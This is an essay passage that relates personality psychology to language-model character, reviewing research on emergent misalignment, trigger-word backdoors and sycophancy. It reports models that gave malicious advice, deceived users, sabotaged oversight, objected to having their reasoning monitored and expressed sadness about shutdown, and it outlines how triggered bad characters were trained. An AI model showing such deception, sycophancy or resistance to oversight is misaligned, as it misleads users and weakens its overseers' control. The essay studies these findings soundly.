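Most personality psychologists came to accept a compromise in which traits form a hierarchy. At the bottom are specific acts, such as talking to a stranger on a train. Repeated acts make up habits, related habits make up a facet, such as gregariousness, and facets belong to broad traits. The usual list of broad traits is the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One widely used questionnaire gives each of them six facets. Those of extraversion include gregariousness, assertiveness and excitement-seeking.

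Some psychologists add higher levels. They group agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism under a factor called stability, and extraversion and openness under one called plasticity. A few put a single general factor of personality above both. The evidence gets weaker at higher levels, because people who like to describe themselves favourably will claim to be agreeable, diligent and calm, and that habit alone would make the three scores correlate.

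The Big Five has no separate factor for honesty, but HEXACO, a rival model with six factors, has one called "honesty-humility". Earlier research had found that people who score high on this trait cheat less. In *Who lies?*, Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 16 studies of dishonest behaviour to get a better estimate of that link.

Psychologists arrived at the broad traits by factor analysis, which looks for a small number of unobserved variables that would account for the correlations among many measured ones. Its basic equation is:

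measured trait = loading × factor + remainder

In symbols, x₁ = λ₁F + e₁ for one measured trait and x₂ = λ₂F + e₂ for another. The loading λ gives the strength of the link between a trait and the factor F. The remainder e covers everything else, including errors of measurement. Suppose that the traits and the factor all have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other. The correlation between the two traits is then the average value of x₁x₂ across people. Multiplying out gives λ₁λ₂F² plus three terms that average to zero, and F² averages to 1, so:

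correlation between x₁ and x₂ = λ₁λ₂

If gregariousness loads on extraversion at 0.7 and assertiveness at 0.6, the two facets should correlate at 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. Loadings can also be inferred from correlations. If ten honesty tests all correlate with each other at 0.2, each would load on a general honesty factor at √0.2, or 0.45, which is the same as the limit on predicting a single act. The factor would explain 20% of the variation in each test and leave 80% unexplained.

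Data can show that the equation is wrong. Four traits have six correlations between them, and a single factor has only four loadings to match all six. For instance, if r₁₂ is the correlation between traits 1 and 2, then r₁₂r₃₄ must equal r₁₃r₂₄, because both products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. When real data violate such constraints, one factor isn't enough. But data that fit them don't show what the factor is. Thomson's hundred influences also produce correlations that fit, on average, and the arithmetic is the same if F is only a convenient summary. Saying that a man goes to parties because of his extraversion adds a causal claim to the statistics.

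### Stable patterns of inconsistency

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argue that averaging wrongly treats much of a person's variation from one situation to the next as noise. They compare the averaging psychologist to a meteorologist who studies only climate. Knowing that San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it doesn't explain the weather on any given day.

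Their main evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child behaved in five kinds of situation:

- Another child teased, provoked or threatened them.
- Another child made a friendly approach.
- An adult praised them.
- An adult warned them.
- An adult punished them by making them sit out an activity.

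The researchers then scored each child relative to the average child in the same situation. This removed the effect of the situation itself, such as most children being nastier when teased, and left a profile of how each child differed from the average.

Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not especially aggressive after a warning. To test whether such profiles were due to chance, the researchers computed each child's profile twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two. If the variation were noise, the correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk. The correlation for verbal aggression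 was 0.48 even when the researchers compared only the three unpleasant situations.

These figures are moderate, and the last of the four is small, but they show that a child's behavior can vary across situations in a stable pattern. Mischel and Shoda attribute these profiles to a stable inner system of interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and plans. Child 28, for example, may have mistaken friendly approaches for mockery. That one belief would explain outbursts that look random to an observer who only counts them. Similarly, two equally touchy children could rank quite differently in every situation because different things provoke them.

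They also looked again at a study of conscientiousness among 63 college students. Students who thought of themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest, but their profiles were stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability. When people call themselves consistent, they may mean that their behavior follows a regular pattern rather than staying at a uniform level.

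However, a collection of unrelated habits would also produce a stable profile. If Child 9 had learned one response to warnings and a separate response to friendliness, and kept both all summer, the two profiles would match just as well. Doris cites the camp study in support of local traits. The profiles show that variation between situations is not mere noise, but to show that one system produces a profile, researchers would have to use the profile to predict the child's behaviour in a sixth situation.

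### Traits as networks

Cramer, van der Sluis and colleagues (2012), in *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium*, reject the idea that a trait is the common cause of the dispositions grouped under it. They think these dispositions cause one another. For example, someone who likes people goes to more parties, makes friends there, and so comes to like people more. This would explain why people who agree with "I like people" also agree with "I like to go to parties", without extraversion causing both answers. On this account, extraversion is a cluster of narrow dispositions that sustain one another, and it emerges from them roughly as a flock emerges from birds flying together.

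A network like this can produce the same correlations as a factor, so a single round of questionnaires usually can't show which one is present. The difference should appear when something changes one disposition directly. Suppose a new flatmate drags a shy man to parties until he enjoys them. If extraversion is a common cause and the flatmate hasn't altered it, the man's liking for people in general should stay the same. If the dispositions form a network, it should rise. A network trait would therefore pass the test of changing together but fail the test of having one basis.

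In their reply, Wilt and colleagues (2012) agree that psychologists shouldn't treat a factor as a real thing merely because factor analysis produced it. But they point out that Cramer and colleagues discuss only genes as possible common causes and leave out theories in which brain systems link genes to behaviour. If, say, a more reactive reward system makes a person seek out company, excitement and status, then extraversion has a common cause. Its parts could also influence one another, and some traits may well be more like networks than others.

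### Differences between people and structure within a person

Nearly all the correlations so far describe how people differ from one another, and they need not describe how anything is organised within one person. For example, fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but any one typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. An employer could sensibly use speed as a sign of accuracy when hiring, but should not expect fewer errors from telling staff to type faster.

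Correlations between tests of honesty could likewise fail to show whether each child has a single disposition to be honest. If every child in a school had such a disposition to exactly the same degree, any differences in their test results would have to come from other sources, such as a liking for athletics or a need for money. The tests might then not correlate at all, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that honesty is only a label. If instead half the schools in a town gave separate lessons against cheating, lying and stealing, and each lesson created a separate habit, the three habits would correlate strongly across the town's children, because the same children had all three lessons. A factor analysis would find one strong factor of honesty, though no child has one disposition behind the three habits.

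The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued that the structure of traits across people is sure to match the structure within each person only if the same statistical model holds for everyone and does not change over time. People rarely meet either condition, because they react to different things and change as they learn. To find out how a trait is organised in one person, a researcher has to follow that person over many occasions, or change something and see what else changes. Factor analyses of language models mostly compare one model with another, so they do not establish how a trait is organised within any one model.

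## The view that a model has one character that moves as a whole

If a language model has a single character, training one trait should change its other traits too. Researchers can test this fairly easily by fine-tuning a copy of the model on examples of one behaviour and then testing it on others, whereas psychologists can rarely change one habit in a person and observe the effect on the rest. The main evidence for this view comes from a model that learned to write insecure code and then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

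### From insecure code to malicious advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with code, and the response contained an undisclosed security flaw. In one example, the code copied a file as requested but also gave everyone permission to alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks.

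The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman, and suggested to a bored user that expired medicines might make them pleasantly woozy. In other answers, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. After the same kind of training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, and weaker models almost never did.

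Three comparisons help to explain why this happened:

- Models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not become misaligned.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned either, if the user in each example had asked for the flaws, say for a class on security.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same broad misalignment.

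The version set in a security class is the most informative, because the code is identical and only the request differs. Writing insecure code is evidently not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the change depends on the intent the examples imply. Someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's code probably means harm, whereas someone who supplies one for a lesson is being helpful.

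Training examples can cause misalignment without containing code or advice. Betley and colleagues told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue nearly 15,000 sequences of numbers, and removed the instruction from the resulting data. The continuations often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A fresh copy of GPT-4o trained on this data gave misaligned answers to some ordinary questions, mostly when the questions were formatted like the training examples. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment.

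In these experiments, quite a wide range of behaviour changed together, as the test requires. Malicious advice, deception and contempt for humans all increased after training that contained none of them. The experiment with the security class also suggests a single explanation for all three, malicious intent, but it doesn't show how a network could come to behave as if it had that intent.

### How the Persona Selection Model explains it

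Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest account of how this could work. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and credit the basic idea to several earlier writers. Their account has four steps:

1. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict a vast collection of text. The text is full of people and fictional characters, and predicting what they do next requires some representation of what they want and believe. The model therefore learns to simulate many personas.
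2. Developers present each conversation to the model as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. The model predicts the Assistant's lines. Pre-training leaves open what the Assistant is like, so the model in effect has a probability distribution over characters that the Assistant might be.
3. Later training, called post-training, supplies examples of what the Assistant does. Each example raises the probability of characters who would have given that response and lowers the probability of the rest.
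4. The result is still a distribution. What a user types narrows it further, and chance affects which character appears in a given conversation.

The third step has the form of Bayes' rule:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(response | character, request)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". As an example with invented numbers, suppose the Assistant could be one of three characters and the training examples contain security flaws nobody asked for.

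| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding a flaw unasked | After one example | After five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 98% | 5% | 80% | under 0.1% |
| Careless coder | 1.5% | 50% | 12% | 14% |
| Saboteur | 0.5% | 90% | 7% | 86% |

The saboteur starts as the least likely character but is much more likely than the others after five examples. If the user had asked for the flaw and all three characters were equally likely to supply it, the probabilities wouldn't change. This explains why training is harmless when the user asks for insecure code for a security class. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

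On this view, a model's traits are unified because they occur together in the people and characters described in the text it learned from. In novels and news reports, people who sabotage strangers also tend to lie and to despise their victims. Training that makes a model more likely to act like a saboteur therefore also makes it more likely to lie and show contempt, even though the training examples contain neither.

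The account also fits an experiment by Betley and colleagues on a base model, a model that has had only pre-training. After they trained it on insecure code, it also became misaligned, at a higher rate than its post-trained counterpart. They urge caution about the exact rates because they had to put each question inside a programming task and some answers were hard to classify. Still, if the spread of misalignment came from something specific to post-training, the base model should not have shown it.

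The Persona Selection Model is weaker than the claim that a model has one character. *The Persona Selection Model* denies that the Assistant must be a single coherent persona across contexts, or that understanding the Assistant would explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues also consider a strict version, on which fine-tuning consists only of updating which character the model enacts, and judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. So the most defensible form of the view is that a model can enact many characters, and that training shifts it from one whole character towards another.

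This view makes a surprisingly hopeful prediction for the company that wants to rid its cautious model of needless refusals. Anyone who knows about computers, however careful, would presumably explain how to kill a frozen process. Such examples are therefore little evidence against caution, and training on them should not change the other three tracks. If the company instead trained the model to answer every alarming request, harmful or not, the examples would favour a reckless character, and the useful tracks would probably weaken too.

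However, the probabilities are easy to choose after seeing the result. If the model trained on insecure code had merely become sloppy, a proponent could have explained that with the same theory by assigning a higher probability to the careless coder. The theory needs to predict results correctly in cases where the character's other traits are clear in advance.

### Old birds and conscious machines

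*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley, Cocola and colleagues, has several such cases. In one experiment, as Marks and colleagues recount, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century. It claimed, for example, that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Writers who use those bird names mostly lived at about that time, so the theory predicts the error about the states, whereas a habit of naming birds would give no reason to expect it.

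Another experiment trained a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless, and none was enough to identify Hitler on its own. The model still took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. The link between these facts and the misalignment is a particular person, since liking Wagner does not tend to make people malicious.

In *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to claim that it is. Its answers then also included objections to having its reasoning monitored, wishes for lasting memory, expressions of sadness about being shut down, and assertions that models deserve moral consideration. The training examples contained none of these opinions. The model still cooperated with users, so its behavior had not simply become worse.

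These results are good evidence that the behaviours have one explanation, because someone who knew which character the examples suggested could have predicted much of the model's other behaviour. They also meet the test of changing together, at least for the behaviours the researchers measured. They don't settle the test of one basis, because a single idea such as "this is the nineteenth century" could in principle affect a model through many separate mechanisms.

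### A shared direction inside the network

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the basis of the change in GPT-4o. They first trained copies of the model on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and all of these produced broad misalignment. Reinforcement learning also produced it when the scores favoured wrong answers, even though the model receives only a score for each answer, which carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that training draws on a representation of misalignment that the model already has.

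They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction and only a few active at once. They measured which of 2.1 million features became more active after the bad training, steered the model with the 1,000 best candidates, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest of the ten features responds mostly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their main comparison. Some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, described themselves as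 having a "bad boy" persona after training that rewarded bad answers.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reached a similar result in 2025 by taking the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. As Wang and colleagues describe it, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many misaligned models made them more aligned. The basis of a trait lies in the weights, not in a direction in the activations. But the weights both produce the direction and respond to it, so one direction that controls many bad behaviours is reasonable evidence that those behaviours share at least part of a basis.

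Other findings weaken the evidence for a single basis. Wang and colleagues kept nine other features, most of which concern sarcasm, satire or fiction, and the features differ in their effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors. Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found separate directions for specific kinds of misalignment, in addition to the general one.

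Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four smaller open-weight models. (This is the computer scientist Clemens Vetter, not the philosopher.) Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice led to misaligned answers between 17% and 35% of the time. Matched training on good advice never raised the rate above 0.5%. In one model, a single feature for a harmful persona raised it to 62% without any bad training. Features picked at random from those the training had shifted had almost no effect on it.

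Here too, there was more than one evil persona. In Gemma 2, three features each produced a different sort of misalignment in response to the same question. One led to declarations of world domination, another to lectures on proper gender roles, and the third to calls for mass mobilisation. In two of the four models, subtracting the feature that was best at causing misalignment failed to restore good behaviour across all three subjects. Shared control of this kind partly meets the test of one basis, but it suggests a small family of related features more than a single switch.

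Vetter and colleagues also traced the features to the kind of text that might have created them. Among a million web documents, the ones that activated the features most told recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The Persona Selection Model would predict roughly this. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. A defender of the theory can explain the difference, since a story about a villain isn't evidence that the Assistant is one. Vetter and colleagues leave open a more mundane explanation, that something about model-generated phrasing causes the misalignment.

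Reversing this misalignment takes very little training. Wang and colleagues retrained a model misaligned by insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well and left 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad character was apparently easier to restore than the narrow coding habit, so the two are at least partly distinct.

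### Training a character directly, and hiding it

If character is what spreads, training on a character should work better than training on mistakes. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic, or "hallucinating", which means confidently making things up. There were 6,000 answers for each character on each subject. They trained models on these answers and, for comparison, on plain incorrect advice.

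Models trained on the evil answers became strongly misaligned, whereas those trained on incorrect advice scored near zero for misalignment. Training on incorrect advice lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge, but training on the evil answers did not. Each character also appeared in subjects other than the one it was trained on. Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes a hidden variable, character, which then governs behaviour across many tasks.

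The comparison probably overstates the difference. Vetter and colleagues got misaligned answers 23% to 27% of the time from the same Llama model using subtly harmful advice, so the near-zero figure may reflect the particular advice Su and colleagues used, or their narrower definition of misalignment. It is also less surprising for a model trained on openly evil answers about health to give evil answers about cars than for a model trained on insecure code to praise tyranny.

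In a further experiment, Su and colleagues trained models to show the bad character in response to a trigger, such as a rare word. They trained each model on 500 questions that began with a trigger and had answers in the bad character, along with 500 that had no trigger and had good answers. The model then behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, when it showed the bad character strongly. Betley and colleagues report the same for training on insecure code, which can produce a model that is misaligned only when the user's message contains a particular word.

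In *Weird Generalization*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaved like that film's evil Terminator, who has the same name and face but opposite aims. The training examples never contained this trigger, but the model's knowledge of the films was enough to connect the year with the evil character.

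Triggers support the claim that a model's character moves as a whole, because a set of behaviours appears and disappears together, as the test of changing together requires. But they count against the claim that the model has one character, because the same weights now hold two, and neither is obviously the model's own. The model is most accurately described as disposed to be malicious if the trigger word appears and helpful if it doesn't, which is a more complicated property than malice or helpfulness.

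There is also a difficulty with calling the hidden variable "character". When the trigger for one of Su and colleagues' traits appeared, that trait rose sharply while the other two stayed low. An evil model did not become a flatterer or a fabricator. This shows that a single trait can extend over many subjects. Whether different traits hang together is another question, and on that one the result points the other way. (A broader study of what happens to 24 traits when one of them is trained gives a fuller answer.)

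### Good answers from a bad character

The most obvious objection is that GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time after being trained on insecure code, which makes it odd to say that its whole character became villainous. One reply is that dispositions can be probabilistic, and that going from no bad answers to about 20% is a very large change. Marks and colleagues reply, more convincingly, that the model has a distribution over characters, so it acts as a villain in some conversations and a helper in others. The villain could then be quite coherent whenever it appears.

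We could test whether each conversation has its own character by asking a model several unrelated questions in one conversation. If it does, bad answers should cluster, so a model that gave bad medical advice would be much more likely to praise a tyrant later in the same conversation. But bad answers could also cluster because models tend to imitate whatever is already in the conversation. To avoid this, researchers could replace the first bad answer with a neutral one before asking the next question, though that might also remove the bad character.

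How misaligned a model appears also depends a good deal on the questions it is asked. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training causes broad misalignment that is uneven across questions. On two large sets of questions, a misaligned model's score on each question correlated at about 0.3 with the same model's score before any post-training. The activations that a question produced before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores after it. Some of the unevenness therefore comes from the questions and the earlier model rather than from the new character.

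### Malice without compliance, and compliance without malice

A more damaging objection comes from Betley and colleagues' own comparisons. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicit requests for harmful help, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become malicious in other ways. Training can therefore weaken either a model's refusals or its goodwill towards humans while leaving the other largely intact.

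Marks and colleagues could easily explain the compliant models, since a servile assistant who does whatever anyone asks is a familiar character and need not wish anyone harm. It is harder to explain a character who wants AI to enslave humanity but refuses to say how to make a bomb. Perhaps post-training included so many refusals that 6,000 coding examples couldn't outweigh them. But that would mean refusal is partly independent of the rest of the character, as the objection claims. The separation may also depend on the training data, because Vetter and colleagues found that training on bad advice weakened features connected with refusal. Still, this result is a reason to doubt that a model's whole character can be judged by what it refuses.

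Training on cheating is another case where a change spreads to some traits but not others. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored 0% on their main measure of misalignment, yet it became more likely to deceive users about tools it didn't have and to sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also somewhat more active than in a comparison model. This fits a more ordinary kind of character, since a person who learned to cheat might well become more deceitful without becoming murderous, but it doesn't fit the idea that all of a model's traits change whenever one does.

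### Is it only a sense of good and bad?

Emergent misalignment might require much less than a character. Insecure code, bad medical advice and praise of tyrants are all bad, and a network trained on text that constantly evaluates things could easily have a general direction for "bad". If training on one of these behaviours pushed the model along that direction, the model would start to produce the others too. The behaviours would then have a shared basis, but it would tell us little about the model's character, just as knowing that a person is wicked tells us much less about them than understanding a specific trait such as their pride.

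This explanation has some support from how networks learn. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which found that a model learns to be misaligned on every subject more easily than on only one. Even without a persona, "give bad advice" is in effect a simpler rule than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else".

The archaic birds and the claims to be conscious are the best reply, because neither lies on a scale from good to bad. The number of states a model says are in the Union, for example, isn't a moral matter. Bad training can also produce different kinds of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and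 colleagues, 2026) compared eight models across thirteen sets of training examples, using 3,202 test items that cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across the eight behaviours.

Different profiles are hard to reconcile with a theory that has only one evaluative direction, since a single number can't describe them. They are just as hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has one character that moves as a whole. They fit best with the idea of many characters, in which insecure code suggests a saboteur and bad medical advice suggests a quack. A defender of that idea should be able to predict which profile each set of examples will produce. So far, Wang and colleagues have found that the activity of their features partly predicts the profiles, but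 no profile matches any single feature.

### Wear and resemblance

Some of the change may have nothing to do with what the examples suggest about a character. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Answers that readers had voted down caused broad misalignment, and the answers with the most votes also caused it, but to a lesser degree. A good chemistry answer is no evidence of malice, so further training of any kind may undo some of what post-training taught. This can't be the whole explanation, because the matched good advice in Vetter and colleagues' experiments caused almost no misalignment, and Domingues and colleagues also found almost none in their matched controls.

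In Betley and colleagues' experiments, asking the model trained on insecure code to answer in a computer format also significantly increased the rate of misaligned answers. This is a difficulty for the single-character view, because a person's malice would hardly depend on the format of their answers. Marks and colleagues can reply that the format resembles the model's training data and so makes the saboteur more likely. But a simpler hypothesis would explain the result equally well, namely that what a model learns from one request carries over to others in proportion to how closely they resemble it. Zhang and colleagues found some direct support for this hypothesis. The more a test question's activations overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similarly training changed both sets of activations.

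## The view that traits are bundles of narrow habits

If what a model learns from one request carries over only to similar requests, a word like "cautious" may refer to separate habits that people have grouped together. This bundle view resembles Doris's claim that people have only local traits, and the austere position in metaphysics that only single-track dispositions exist. There is also an argument for it that those views lack, because we know where a model's habits come from. Developers assemble post-training data from many sets of examples, each with its own purpose, such as teaching the model to write code or to turn down dangerous requests. This procedure doesn't force a model to connect what it learned about nerve agents with what it learned about doubtful dates. Users notice that a careful person would behave well in both cases, so they call the model cautious.

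If traits are bundles of narrow habits, a model should be able to lose one part of a trait and keep the rest, and its behaviour should sometimes depend on accidental features of its training examples. Sycophancy is the best trait to test this on, because researchers have separated its components more thoroughly than those of any other trait.

### Habits that follow the training data

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3 to particular training examples. They could do this because Tülu 3's developers released all of its training data. One set of about 11,000 prompts taught the model to push back against users and be less sycophantic. About 250 of these were questions about when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the right response was to deny that they had invented it. After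 training, Tülu 3 also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

To check the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. The models denied fewer true inventions when the examples about false inventions were removed, or when questions about true inventions were added with correct answers. The developers had wanted the model to resist false claims, but it had partly learned to say no to questions of the form "When did X invent Y?", which is very close to what Ryle called a habit.

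A stranger trigger was the word "elucidate", which appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data. 85% of those cases come from a single set of coding problems, and the model sometimes answers formally worded questions about language with computer code. Commercial models make similar mistakes, although outsiders can't trace the causes. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request for code, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers.

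Murray and colleagues found these cases with a program that searches for failures, so their results don't show how common such failures are. But the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. When the researchers reworded each prompt in 20 ways, the models' failure rates were usually still in the tens of percent.

One result counts against a purely narrow reading. When Murray and colleagues left out all 11,000 prompts about pushing back, the models also became less likely to reject true inventions. Examples on other subjects had apparently made the models more ready to contradict people in general. The training had therefore produced both a narrow habit and something broader.

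### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for agreeing with false claims, praising users too much and holding back criticism. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts these behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Forty-four of the papers studied explicit agreement with checkable errors, while only one studied implicit deference to a user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work.

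They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed about what it is. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.184, while the average across all the experts had a reliability of 0.96. As the Spearman–Brown formula shows, the second figure is high because there were so many experts, not because any two of them agreed closely. The experts' average rating was 1.74 for unwarranted praise and 0.21 for language that conveys deference.

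Disagreement about the word "sycophancy" means that two tests of it may measure different things, though it doesn't show that the behaviours are unconnected. Even the most studied behaviour lacks the motive that the word suggests, which is to flatter important people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions along with a user's wrong answer, and the models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Each model's rate changed by at most 4.4 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with models agreeing more often with "I believe" than with "they believe". A wish to please important people would not predict this pattern, but a habit of going along with whoever is in the conversation might.

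### Models that resist one kind and not another

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for what it calls social sycophancy, or protecting the user's self-image too much. It measured whether a model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving clear advice, accepts the user's assumptions, and takes the user's side in a quarrel, whichever side that is. For most of these measures, it compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. On general requests for advice, the models validated users 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people.

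OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025. On some measures, Cheng and colleagues found a large improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-4o avoided clear advice 78 percentage points more often than people did, and GPT-5 only 32 points. GPT-4o took both sides of a quarrel in 40% of cases, and GPT-5 in 22%. But when users stated a doubtful assumption, such as that they had never had a relationship because of self-improvement, GPT-5 accepted it 95% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. No other model tested accepted such assumptions more often than GPT-5.

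Making a model more truthful can have an equally uneven effect. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Llama-70B that other researchers had adjusted to give truthful answers. Its excess validation on general advice fell from 56 points to 18, but the share of cases in which it took both sides of a quarrel fell only from 67% to 62%. It accepted doubtful assumptions more often than before.

Rankings of models can also reverse from one benchmark to another. SycEval, which tests whether models give way when a user disputes a fact, rated Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, whereas ELEPHANT rated Gemini the least. Ye and colleagues argue that if sycophancy were one thing, at least one of the benchmarks would have to be wrong.

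The reversal is weaker evidence than the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Different benchmarks often test different versions of a model, and a ranking only compares models with one another. Some of the behaviours may be poor examples of sycophancy, since vague advice to a stranger is sometimes sensible. Still, a company that tested only for agreement with false claims could easily release a model that uncritically accepts its users' assumptions.

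### What models say about their traits

Describing oneself as agreeable is also a behaviour, and it seems to be a separate track. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models personality questionnaires and then tasks on which people's behaviour tends to go with particular traits. In the sycophancy task, a model judged a moral dilemma, read a user's conflicting opinion, and judged the dilemma again. The researchers counted how often the model changed its answer to match the user's.

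The models' questionnaire answers did not predict much about how they behaved on tasks. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the direction psychologists have found in people, about what guessing would give. Judged by the questionnaires alone, the models seemed to have well-organised characters, because post-training had made their answers more stable and models that described themselves as conscientious also tended to describe themselves as self-controlled, as people do.

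Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable. The models' agreeableness scores rose sharply, but the instruction had a weak and inconsistent effect on how often they gave way to users. This is awkward for the single-character view, because an instruction to be agreeable ought to bring out an agreeable character, and agreeable characters usually give way.

However, the human pattern may be the wrong standard. A model's agreeableness could be a real trait that appears in tone or patience and has little to do with moral dilemmas. The gap may also shrink as models improve. The largest Qwen model matched the human direction 82% of the time, clearly better than chance, but the other large models did not clearly beat chance. None of the 12 models was a reasoning model.

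### Separating agreement from praise

A model could behave inconsistently and still have one mechanism for sycophancy that some situations activate more than others. To test this, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked inside several models for three behaviours:

- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a user's false claim, for example that 18 − 12 = 5.
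- **Genuine agreement:** the model repeats a user's true claim.
- **Sycophantic praise:** the model flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true.

The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no view. If the model agreed with a false claim, it was therefore unlikely to be out of ignorance. They computed a direction for each behaviour.

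Vennemeyer and colleagues compared directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. The model seems to represent first that an answer agrees with the user, and only later whether the agreement is sycophantic. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. The same pattern appeared in four other models, which ranged from 4 billion to 70 billion weights.

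They then steered the models along each direction and compared the change in the intended behaviour with the larger of the changes in the other two. In Qwen3-30B, the intended change was about 23 times the larger unintended change for sycophantic agreement, 22 times for praise and 17 times for genuine agreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratios were about 7, 37 and 8.

Vennemeyer and colleagues explain why earlier researchers could still steer "sycophancy" with one direction. A direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so adding it changes all of them. Successfully steering a trait with one direction is therefore poor evidence that the trait has one basis.

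### What a double dissociation proves

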